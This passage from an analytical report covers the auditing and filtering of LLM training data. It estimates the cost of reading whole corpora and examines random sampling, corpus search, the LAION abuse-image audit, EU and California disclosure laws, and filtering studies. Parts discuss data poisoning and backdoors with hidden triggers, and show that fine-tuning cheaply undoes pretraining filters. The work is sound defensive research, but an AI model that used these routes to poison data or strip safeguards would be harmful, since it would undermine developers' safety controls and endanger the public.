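Investigators could find a planted document or a leaked key by reading the whole corpus. Wang and colleagues ruled out such a reading in their 2024 survey, but did not estimate how much work it would take.

### 375,000 years of reading

FineWeb's first release has 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words. At 250 words a minute, a normal speed for silent reading, one person would need about 750 million hours to read it, or 375,000 years at 2,000 working hours a year. The 30 trillion tokens that Microsoft AI reports for its own model would take twice as long. FineWeb has since grown to 18.5 trillion tokens, which adds nearly 90,000 years of reading.

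The cost depends mainly on wages. At 15 dollars an hour per reader, including supervision, having one person read each page would cost about 11 billion dollars. Having three people read each page, so that a majority can settle disagreements, would raise the cost to 34 billion. At 2 dollars an hour, a single reading would cost 1.5 billion. The richest AI companies could pay such sums, but they would also have to recruit 375,000 people to finish within a year. These figures assume ordinary prose, and checking source code for security flaws would take much longer.

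Even if readers skimmed at ten times the speed, checking the data would take 37,500 working years. Skimming also works best on pages that are harmful throughout. The comments that Graf and colleagues planted under web pages averaged 37.5 words, and a skimmer could easily miss one at the bottom of a long article.

Post-training data is sometimes small enough to check by hand. Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour with 6,000 examples of insecure code. At two minutes per example, one reviewer could check them all in 200 hours, or five working weeks. Since so few examples can change a model so much, a developer with a limited budget for human reviewers would do well to spend it on post-training data first.

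### What a random sample can find

Reading a random sample is the obvious alternative to reading everything. If a share p of the documents is bad, a document picked at random is harmless with probability 1 − p, and n such documents are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one bad document, the reader needs that probability to be no more than 0.05:

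(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which for small p means n ≈ 3/p

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up. The table applies the rule to three shares from earlier studies, allowing two minutes per document.

| What the reader is looking for | Share of documents | Documents to read | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages that GPT-4o labelled toxic in FineWeb | 3.9% | About 77 | Under 3 hours |
| Files that a virus scanner flagged in The Stack v2 | 0.009% | About 33,000 | 1,100 hours |
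| 250 poisoned documents in a billion | 0.000025% | 12 million | 400,000 hours |

In the last row, a reader would need 200 working years to have a good chance of seeing a single poisoned document. They would also have to recognise it as poisoned, and it might look like an odd technical note.

Measuring how common something is takes more reading than finding one example. An estimate based on about 100 bad documents has a margin of error of roughly 20 per cent. To find that many toxic pages in FineWeb, one person would have to read about 2,600 pages, which would take two weeks. To find that many examples of malware at the rate in the table, they would have to read 1.1 million files, which would take 18 working years.

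By the same rule, a reader who finds no poison in a million random documents can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than three in every million documents in the corpus are poisoned. A corpus of a billion documents could still contain up to 3,000 poisoned ones, twelve times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor that produced gibberish.

These figures hold only if readers recognise every bad document they see. If they recognise only half, they need a sample twice as large.

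Auditors can check fewer documents if they know where to look. If all 250 poisoned documents were on a known one per cent of websites, a sample from those sites would need only about 120,000 documents instead of 12 million. But a poisoner has good reason to use websites that nobody suspects. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare problems, although it works well for measuring common ones such as pornography or hateful text.

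### Problems that more readers would not solve

Readers disagree even on easier questions than whether a page is harmful. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, had two researchers separately check each company's documents against written criteria. The two disagreed in 138 of 1,300 cases, or more than one in ten. People deciding whether an article is propaganda or merely one-sided would presumably disagree more often.

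Some harmful content looks harmless to anyone without specialist knowledge. Even programmers argued for years about the web server flaw that Akhoundali and colleagues traced. A general reader would be very unlikely to spot such a flaw, or an incorrect medicine dose.

Checking training data by hand can also harm the people who do it. In 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in Time magazine that workers in Kenya had labelled descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture for OpenAI, which wanted to train a detector of toxic text. They took home less than 2 dollars an hour. All four workers he interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. Their passages had been selected for their content, and a reader of random web pages would see far fewer like them. Still, if 3.9 per cent of FineWeb's pages are toxic, a person who reads 240 pages a day will see about nine toxic ones.

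Reviewing documents one at a time can also miss harm that comes from combining them. Someone may describe an illness in a forum post under a pseudonym, while a different page connects the pseudonym to a real name. A reviewer who saw only one of these pages would have no reason to remove it, but a model trains on both. A page can also become harmful after it is reviewed, as pages containing old Google Maps keys did when those keys began to give access to Gemini.

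### Manual audits of multilingual corpora

Language is a further obstacle, because a reviewer who knows only English can't judge a page in Latvian or Yoruba. *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), the best-known attempt to deal with this, examined 205 single-language corpora from five public datasets, including mC4, the multilingual version of C4. About 50 volunteers, who between them spoke some 70 languages well, read random samples of typically around 100 lines from each corpus and judged whether each line was usable text in the right language.

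At least 15 of the corpora contained no usable text, and in many others fewer than half of the sentences were acceptable. Some were labeled with the wrong language. The worst problems were in languages with little text online, where a developer is least likely to employ someone who can read the data. Kreutzer and colleagues also found that people could often spot these problems without speaking the language, for example when a supposed collection of sentences consists mostly of menus and product codes.

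This audit succeeded because the faults were common. If half of a corpus is rubbish, a reader will notice within a few lines. But by the 3/p rule, a fault that does not appear in a sample of 100 lines could still affect 3 per cent of the corpus, and malware or planted text would normally be much rarer than that. The audit is good evidence that developers released datasets without looking at them and that a few hours of reading would have helped, but it is not evidence that the same method could find an attack.

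### Searching a whole corpus

Software can search every document, which removes the limits of sampling. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) presents a set of tools for this and criticizes builders for usually describing how they made a corpus without documenting its contents. The tools count how often items such as word sequences and web domains occur, and they find documents that contain a given text. The researchers applied them to ten corpora, including C4 and The Pile, and found that about half of the documents in RedPajama, a popular text corpus, were duplicates.

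Counting phrases can reveal a strange one that nobody thought to look for if it occurs a million times, because it will rise to the top of the list. Counting won't reveal 250 poisoned documents in a billion, since millions of harmless phrases also occur 250 times. A search can find a single document among billions, but only if someone knows which words to search for.

Such searches have become fast. In *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) used Elasticsearch, a standard search program, to build an index that lists the documents that contain each word, like the index of a book. Indexing one 363-gigabyte snapshot of FineWeb took less than nine hours. The researchers then indexed about 1.5 terabytes of text in German, French, Italian and Swiss German. This text came from a version of FineWeb-2, the multilingual successor to FineWeb, that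 the public Swiss AI project had filtered to train its own model.

Exact-phrase searches of the German text took less than a tenth of a second on average. Searches that allowed for spelling mistakes took about 3.5 seconds. The index does not cover all of FineWeb or FineWeb-2. The researchers had also started on an English collection of 95 snapshots, but had not finished combining the parts, so they tested three snapshots.

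Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched for slurs and curses from a published list, and for misinformation phrases that ChatGPT had suggested. Their results show why an audit can't stop at finding matches. The top results for a rude German phrase meaning "shut up" included a page from a joke encyclopedia and an advertisement for a mug. A search for "vaccines cause autism" returned a page claiming that Japanese data proved the link, a report on a court that had rejected it, and a blog post that asked whether vaccines cause autism and answered "No".

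Someone still has to read the documents that a search finds. The 53 German terms matched an average of about 7,600 documents each, or roughly 400,000 in total, counting a document once for each term it matched. At two minutes per document, one person would need nearly seven working years to read them. The true total may be higher, because Elasticsearch stops counting at 10,000 matches per search unless the user changes that setting.

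Word searches also miss harmful text that contains none of the listed words, such as a new slur, a conspiracy theory told in polite language or a bomb recipe that never uses the word "bomb". The researchers' index can match misspellings and different word endings, but not paraphrases. Backdoors are even harder for an auditor to find, because only the attacker knows the trigger.

Search is much more useful once an auditor has found one poisoned document. The auditor can then search for its unusual phrases and may find the rest within seconds if the attacker reused the wording. DFRLab counted Pravda pages in Common Crawl in a similar way, since its researchers already knew the network's web addresses. A developer that keeps a searchable copy of its training data would be better prepared for an incident, even if it never finds anything by browsing, because investigators could test a suspicion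 in an afternoon.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published an audit of the dataset, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, which reported that some of the links led to images of child sexual abuse.

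Thiel could not browse the images, because possessing such material is a crime even for researchers. He relied mainly on hash matching. Child-protection organisations keep databases of hashes, or fingerprints, of known abuse images. These hashes are perceptual, so unlike cryptographic hashes, they stay nearly the same when someone resizes or recompresses a picture. A program can compare each picture's hash with the database, so no researcher has to look at the picture.

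He found 3,226 suspected entries, about one in every 1.8 million, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. By the 3/p rule, someone looking at random pictures would have had to view more than 5 million for a good chance of seeing even one suspected entry.

A hash database can identify only pictures that someone has already reported. Thiel partly overcame this limit by using a classifier and searching for pictures similar to known ones, and outside experts confirmed some new cases. He also started with pictures that LAION's own software had rated as very likely to be unsafe, so the true number is probably higher than he found.

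LAION withdrew the dataset when the report came out. In August 2024 it published a new version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations. This fixed the public dataset but did not affect copies people had already downloaded or models developers had already trained. The material had been in a public dataset for well over a year before anyone reported it at this scale, although anyone could download the list and LAION had run its own safety software on it.

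There is no database of fingerprints for most of the harmful text in a corpus. Antivirus signatures for malware are the closest equivalent. A false claim or a racist argument has no fixed form to fingerprint, since a writer can reword it each time.

### What companies reveal about their training data

All of these audits required a copy of the data. Most companies do not publish theirs, so outsiders can rely only on what the companies choose to disclose. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores large AI developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about their disclosures. Its most recent edition, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. Thirty-four of the questions concern the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power.

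The companies averaged 9.2 out of 34 on this part. Mistral and Midjourney scored 0, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most 3 each. Only one of the 34 questions, about who supplied the computing power, got a satisfactory answer from a large majority of the companies.

The average score for the whole index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues interpret this as a decline in transparency, and some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped disclosing how much computing power it had used. But the researchers had also changed the test, writing 55 new questions, making some of the others stricter and keeping only nine unchanged. The number of companies that submitted their own reports also fell from 14 to seven, and the researchers had to work from public documents for the other six. The low scores for 2025 are therefore better evidence of poor transparency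 than the size of the fall is.

Twenty of the questions concern data. They cover the largest sources of each type, the size of the dataset, its languages, and the methods and purposes of any filtering. None covers how much malware, private information or hateful text the data contains. IBM scored 95 out of 100 overall, the highest in the index's history, but an outsider can tell almost nothing from that score about how much harmful material its models trained on. The question about whether any third party has direct access to the data is more promising, because a third party with access could run the searches described above.

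Developers can publish a model without publishing its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the kind of training data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. It also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model with the data and training code, so full disclosure is possible, at least for a public project.

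Companies say little about their training data, both to protect trade secrets and because a detailed list of sources could help authors and publishers sue them. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* argues that copyright lawsuits have made vague disclosures easier to defend than specific ones.

### The European and Californian disclosure laws

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models, which include the LLMs behind most chatbots, must publish what the European Commission calls a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. This duty began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For models released before the duty began, developers have until August 2027 to comply. Developers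 who publish their models under an open licence must still provide the summary.

Few companies hurried to publish summaries of their training data. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, looked for summaries and found five to assess, mostly from open-source projects. Four passed, and those from Hugging Face and the Swiss AI project received top marks throughout. The summary for Microsoft's Phi model failed. In March 2026 the researchers found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They argue that if small research teams can write one without great difficulty, wealthy companies can too.

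The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, within a month of gaining the power to do so. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* states that one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor joined informal compliance talks. A Commission spokesman's account in Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) suggests that "more than 30" was the total for all the requests, including some about safety instead. The number of companies without a summary is therefore uncertain.

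A company that ignores a request for information or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, describes the Commission's approach before August as very cooperative. He reads the requests as a sign that regulators now expect companies to have their documents ready. In October 2026 the news site Arab48 reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies. The Commission had not named the companies, and a request does not establish that anyone has broken the law.

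California has a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of generative AI systems that Californians can use must post a general description of their training data on their websites. The description must cover the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size and when the data was collected. It must also state whether the data includes copyrighted works or personal information, and whether the developer cleaned or modified it.

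### Would a summary reveal harmful content?

Lawmakers designed both sets of rules largely for people who want to know whether a company used their work or personal details, and the rules serve that purpose much better than they serve security. An author would learn something important from finding a pirate library among the listed sources, but someone worried about malware would learn very little from the same list.

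For a security researcher, the most useful part of the European summary is probably its list of websites. The Commission's template asks large companies to name the 10 per cent of domains from which they collected the most material. Most domains supply very little text, so a propaganda site with tens of thousands of pages could be on the list. A researcher could then check the list for Pravda addresses.

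A lapsed domain with one planted page would almost certainly fall outside the top 10 per cent. For a poisoned comment, the list would name only the website that hosted it, which might be a respectable newspaper's. Harmful and harmless pages can also share a domain, so an entry for GitHub would not show whether the company had collected a virus or a calculator program. The list also describes what the company collected, before filtering removes some of it from the training data.

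The template also requires a general description of any measures to remove illegal content. A company can satisfy this by stating that it used blocklists and classifiers, without reporting how much they removed or missed. Most of the harmful material in a corpus is legal anyway, including insecure code and most false claims about medicine. Companies can answer California's question about personal information with a yes or no, and the correct answer for any large web corpus is yes.

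The Swiss project shows that a good disclosure grade reveals little about the content of the training data. Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched part of the project's data and found thousands of documents containing words from a list of slurs and abuse. Many of those documents were doubtless harmless, like the advertisement for the mug. But outsiders could examine them only because the project had made its data available, and no one would have found them from its summary alone.

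Companies could publish far more informative figures without giving away their data. Lozhkov and colleagues reported how many files their virus scanner had removed from The Stack v2, and any developer could publish similar counts for code, leaked keys and known abuse images. A developer could also have independent experts read 2,600 random documents from its final training text and publish the share they judged harmful. The reading would take each expert about two weeks, and neither law requires such a review.

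## Do automatic filters work, and what do they cost?

Nobody can read a whole corpus, so developers rely on software to decide which documents to drop. These filters miss some harmful text and remove some useful text. Researchers also disagree about whether removing harmful text always makes a model easier to control.

### Lists, classifiers and judges

The filters that need the least computing power compare a page with a list. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) identifies adult pages in OSCAR, a multilingual web corpus, by checking their addresses against a list of about 3.7 million entries. The list comes from a collection that schools often use to control internet access. Checking addresses is very fast because the computer doesn't need to read the pages. But the list also covers some social networks where users may post adult material, so it can catch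 harmless posts too. Other filters check the text itself against a list of words. Antivirus signatures and the patterns that find phone numbers are similar but more specialised lists.

A classifier costs more. It is usually a small neural network that reads a document and gives it a score, such as 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The Perspective API, from Google's Jigsaw unit, learned to score toxicity from online comments that people had rated. Mendu and colleagues tested it on the 491 web pages that their experts had labelled. Its precision was 0.80 but its recall was 0.51, so it missed about half of the toxic pages. They explain that the Perspective API learned mainly from hateful, sexual and biased comments, while their test also covered self-harm and illegal activities.

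Using a large language model to classify each document takes the most computing power of any option. GPT-4o found 79 per cent of the toxic pages in the same test. A language model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to read a token, and about six to train on it. Filtering an entire corpus with a 70-billion-parameter model would therefore take more than three times as much computing power as training a 7-billion-parameter model on that corpus.

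Developers can save most of this cost by training a small classifier on a large model's labels, as Mendu and colleagues did with HarmFormer, and save more by running the classifier only on documents that a word list selects. But the classifier copies the large model's mistakes, and it can't catch harmful documents that the word list missed. If the list catches 90 per cent of the harmful documents and the classifier recognises 90 per cent of those, the two together catch 81 per cent.

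### Choosing a threshold

A classifier only gives each document a score, so the developer has to choose the score above which to remove documents. The table shows how this choice affects a hypothetical corpus of a million documents, 10,000 of them harmful. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Harmful documents removed | Harmful documents missed | Harmless documents removed | Precision |
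|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 8,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 | 29% |
| 0.3 | 9,500 | 500 | 100,000 | 9% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 removes another 1,500 harmful documents and 80,000 harmless ones. Precision falls sharply because harmless documents outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them removes a lot of harmless text.

The right threshold depends on the developer's purpose. A developer who wants less pornography can tolerate a few thousand missed pages, while one who wants a model to know nothing about a particular weapon may accept losing a tenth of the corpus. Even at the lowest threshold in the table, the filter misses 500 documents, which would probably include poisoned documents written to look ordinary.

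### What C4's word list removed

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, measured the effect of C4's "bad words" list by rebuilding the corpus with and without it. Without the list, C4 had 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens. With it, there were 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens. (They used a different tokenizer from the one behind the usual figure of 172 billion.)

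The list therefore removed about 8 per cent of the documents but 21 per cent of the text. The removed documents averaged 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for those that stayed. This is to be expected from a rule that rejects a page for a single listed word. Longer pages have more chances to contain one, so a novel or a long court judgment is more likely to be rejected than a short insult.

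Dodge and colleagues also found that the list disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, including documents written in African American English and documents that discussed gay, lesbian or transgender people. A word that is obscene on one page may be part of ordinary conversation or a discussion of identity on another, and a list cannot distinguish these uses. A model trained on the remaining text has less opportunity to learn how these groups write about themselves.

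### Toxicity filters and the ability to recognise toxicity

Dodge and colleagues examined the text that a filter removed, while Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, examined how filtering affects the model. They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4 and The Pile. To filter for toxicity, they removed documents that scored above one of five Perspective API thresholds between 0.95 and 0.3. They then fine-tuned each model on the same tasks, so that any consistent difference would come from pretraining.

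Models trained on data filtered for toxicity wrote less toxic text, but they were worse at answering questions and at recognising toxicity in other people's writing. A company that wants a model to moderate comments needs that second ability. Models trained on data filtered for quality did better on most tasks, even though they had less data, but wrote more toxic text.

Quality and toxicity filters conflict because toxic text is often well written. Longpre and colleagues found that highly toxic documents had higher average quality than less toxic ones. Books were the most toxic source in The Pile and also contained high-quality text. A developer who selects for good prose therefore won't necessarily reduce toxicity, and may increase it.

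The toxicity filter may help less than it appears to, because Longpre and colleagues used the Perspective API both to remove documents and to score the models' output. A model could score better by avoiding the kinds of toxicity that Perspective detects while still producing other kinds. The researchers also warn that "toxic" in their results means only that the classifier flagged the text.

### Adding 4chan to the training data

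If a model needs examples of toxic text to recognise it, training on some toxic text might also make the model easier to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with about a billion parameters on text from C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The share of 4chan data ranged from 0 to 25 per cent.

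Their explanation starts from the way a network represents ideas as directions in its internal activity. A network usually has more ideas to represent than it has dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues measure the entanglement of idea i as

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where vᵢ is the direction for idea i, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means that the direction overlaps with no other, and a value of 1 means that it lies along the same line as another. In a tiny artificial network, ideas that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and adding examples of them reduced the entanglement. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with the direction for something harmless, suppressing one will damage the other.

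They then reduced the toxicity of the larger models by steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from the toxic direction while it writes. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. The last column is the loss on ordinary web text, which rises when steering damages the model's general ability.

| 4chan in the data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
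|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| None | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| None | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean model, but with weak steering it was less toxic on both tests. In the last two rows, where both models had lost roughly the same amount of general ability, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts. Its advantage is therefore less consistent than the paper's title suggests.

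The benefit also depended on how the models were corrected. After training on pairs of better and worse answers, the clean model scored 38.9 on ToxiGen and the 4chan model scored 27.5. After ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, they scored 39.3 and 37.6. The benefit of steering began to shrink once 4chan text made up more than 10 per cent of the training data.

Li and colleagues claim to give a "definitive answer" to whether developers should filter toxic text, which is too strong a claim for models of this size. They kept the amount of C4 text constant, so the 4chan models also had more training data in total, and they did not test adding the same amount of harmless forum text. Steering is also a weak protection for a model that anyone can download, because a user who turns it off gets the more toxic of the two models.

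### Removing knowledge of biological threats

A developer worried about weapons wants to keep particular facts out of the model, rather than prevent a behaviour such as insulting people. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering could do this for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and change. To avoid working with truly dangerous information, they used questions about dual-use biology from a public test called WMDP-Bio.

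The researchers built a filter with two stages. The first uses a list of about 6,000 key terms, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary from EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind much of the work. A large language model extracted the terms from 24,453 scientific documents on these topics. Documents that contain fewer than two of the terms pass without further checks, and more than 90 per cent did. In the second stage, a classifier called ModernBERT identifies which of the remaining documents to remove. The researchers trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents.

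Running the classifier took an estimated 0.83 per cent as much computing power as training the model. The complete filtering run lasted about a day and a half on 80 high-end Nvidia processors. This is a small expense for a company that plans to train a large model.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included more scientific material. Their "strong" filter, which used only the word list, removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of those in the later stage. When the classifier reviewed the later material, the share removed fell to 4.96 per cent, because the classifier kept nearly half of what the word list had rejected.

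Despite losing so much harmless text, the filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that standard tests may not reveal everything the models lost.

A model can score well on the multiple-choice test WMDP-Bio without knowing the material. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent, while random guessing should score 25 per cent. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the choices side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

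The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as earlier post-training safeguards did. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics.

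*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller effect from an experiment at Anthropic. The researchers used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. The model's accuracy on a test of harmful abilities fell by 33 per cent relative to random guessing, while it kept its useful abilities.

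### Limits of ignorance

A model that has not learned a fact can still use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. An agent with a search tool could find such documents itself, but a person who could do the same search would gain less from having the model.

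Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the abstracts, so it addressed a weakness that filtering had left. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the document. O'Brien writes on the forum LessWrong that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, and worries that companies are treating it as a robust solution.

The researchers also tried adding false information about biology to the training data, hoping it would displace the truth. This did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the biology tests. The researchers suspect the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

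Removing toxic text seems to make models harder to correct, while removing biology text made them safer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the result depends on what the developer wants to prevent. Making a weapon requires precise facts, which come from a small part of the corpus. Insulting people or agreeing to a harmful request requires no special knowledge, so a model can do it without training on any particular document. They present this as speculation, and nobody has yet tested it by applying the same filter to both facts and behaviors in the same model. The explanation fits the results so far, and if it is right, success with biology would be weak evidence that filtering works for hate or propaganda.

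### Filtering single tokens

Document filters are wasteful when only a few sentences are harmful. An article about growing vegetables indoors may mention salmonella once, and a filter aimed at disease must keep or discard the whole article. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), a classifier scores each token instead. The training program then ignores the model's predictions for the flagged tokens. In a second version, it also replaces those tokens with a placeholder in the model's input.

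Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and tried to remove medical ability from language models while keeping ability in biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. When both methods reduced medical ability to the same level, filtering tokens did less damage to biology than filtering documents. The largest models scored near chance on two medical exams, whether the researchers had filtered tokens or documents.

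Filtering also had more effect on larger models. Rathi and Radford compared sizes by estimating how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as each filtered one. For the largest models, this was about one-thirtieth of the power actually used with document filtering, and about one seven-thousandth with the placeholder method.

The second figure is probably an extrapolation. With the usual balance of model size and data, computing power grows with the square of the number of parameters, so the largest model would have used only about 900 times as much computing power as the smallest unfiltered one. This kind of filtering also interferes most directly with the ability to predict medical text. The figure is better evidence that the effect grows than of its exact size.

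To measure how easily an attacker could undo the filtering, they fine-tuned the models on medical papers and did the same to a model whose medical knowledge they had tried to remove after training. At the largest size, the attack needed 13 times as many tokens against the placeholder method as against that model, but only 1.5 times as many against document filtering. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, although the two studies used different subjects and different measures of recovery.

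A model can apparently learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline health questions but answer others. The model with the placeholder method refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of other questions. The model with document filtering refused other questions almost as often as health questions. Rathi and Radford think refusal is easier in this case because the model only has to recognise unfamiliar text, rather than judge whether a familiar word is being used abusively.

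When the researchers deliberately added errors to the classifier's labels, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. They could compensate with a lower threshold and a larger model, because a larger model can learn the permitted subjects from less text. This only works for a developer who can afford the extra computing power and accept some loss of performance everywhere.

### Undoing a filter for less than 100 dollars

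*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the effort needed to undo a filter. A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, much as an LLM learns from text. Biologists use these models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein, but someone could misuse them to design a dangerous virus. Maiwald and colleagues removed different sets of viral proteins from the data, then trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

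As in Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering affected the larger models more. It made them worse at predicting viral proteins but barely changed their predictions for other proteins. But about three-quarters of the largest model's loss came from one family, the retroviruses, and the model still predicted the effects of mutations in influenza's family nearly as well as before.

Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost ability. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor and cost 47 to 79 dollars. Assuming six operations per parameter per token, the fine-tuning took less than half a per cent of the computing power used to train the model. Restoring the ability cost more for larger models but was cheap at every size.

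Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than 100 dollars. They describe the 10,000 steps as enough to recover the lost performance, while O'Brien and colleagues emphasise how long the filter's effect lasted. Both descriptions fit a safeguard that is strong compared with the alternatives but still cheap to remove.

The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable data. O'Brien and colleagues expect getting that data to be the harder part, and note that building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than 200,000 dollars. Data for protein models is easier to get because viral protein sequences are in public databases. Harmful web pages are between these two cases in difficulty. A page filtered out of a corpus is still on the web, and an attacker could run a similar filter over Common Crawl to collect what the developer discarded.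 They would still need to separate the useful documents from the many harmless ones.

A company that keeps a model on its own servers decides who may fine-tune it and on what data, so none of this applies directly to such a model. An outsider's easiest way around the filter is to paste the information it removed into the prompt.

### Why cyber security is harder to filter than biology

The filtering experiments described above removed text that was toxic or about biology, medicine or weapons, so they do not measure how well a filter would work on text about hacking. There are several reasons to expect it to work less well.

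Attack code is harder to filter by vocabulary than the biology EleutherAI targeted. EleutherAI describes its blocked terms as relatively unique to discussions of that biology, but attack code uses the vocabulary of ordinary programming, in which "shell", "injection", "payload" and "execute" all have innocent uses. A classifier that considers context would do better than a list, but it would have to process much more of the corpus, since so many programming pages would contain a blocked word.

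Defenders also need material on hacking. A filter based on Mendu and colleagues' categories would keep tutorials on ethical hacking, but these may teach a model the same steps as a guide for criminals. Removing both would leave the model less able to warn programmers about SQL injection or find flaws in an insecure web server.

Even a filter that removed all writing about attacks might leave much of a model's hacking ability intact. Finding a flaw in a program mostly requires understanding what the program does, which a model learns from millions of harmless files. If O'Brien and colleagues are right that filtering works best on precise facts from a few documents, hacking is a poor candidate. An attacker with the target's source code can also put it in the prompt, where filtering the training data gives no protection. Filtering might also weaken related skills. In Rathi and Radford's experiments,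 removing medical text made models slightly worse at biology, so removing text about hacking might make them worse at programming, one of the main uses of LLMs.

Some narrower filtering may still be worthwhile. A developer could remove malware source code and ready-made exploits for particular products while keeping explanations of how the flaws arise and how to fix them. The model would then be less useful to unskilled attackers but nearly as useful to defenders, although attackers could still find many of those exploits with an ordinary search.

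Rathi and Radford acknowledge that filtering is hard to get right for dual-use information. They suggest that a company could offer the public a filtered model and give trusted users a more capable one. In their experiments, filtering had most of its effect early in training, so a developer could add the removed material later without restarting training. Anthropic has tested another form of access control, called GRAM, but not on any of its Claude models. The company warns that some dual-use abilities may be so closely tied to general knowledge that neither filtering nor methods like GRAM can separate them cleanly.

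### What developers say they filter

Rathi and Radford say that most leading laboratories do some filtering of training data for safety, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Besides adult sites, personal details and low-quality text, some companies now filter out information about weapons.

Outsiders learn much less about how well filtering works. O'Brien and colleagues reviewed statements that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, had published by 2025 about harmful pretraining data. None of the developers gave precise details of what they filtered, how they filtered it, how much they removed or how they checked the result. Even Microsoft AI's page counts do not show how many of the discarded pages were dangerous.

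Developers of biological models have been more specific about their filters. According to Maiwald and colleagues, the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The developers of ESM3-open excluded a large set of viral proteins and published the effect on the model's predictions, so other researchers could test what the filter had achieved. An LLM developer could likewise publish the precision and recall of its weapons filter.

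### The same tools for censorship

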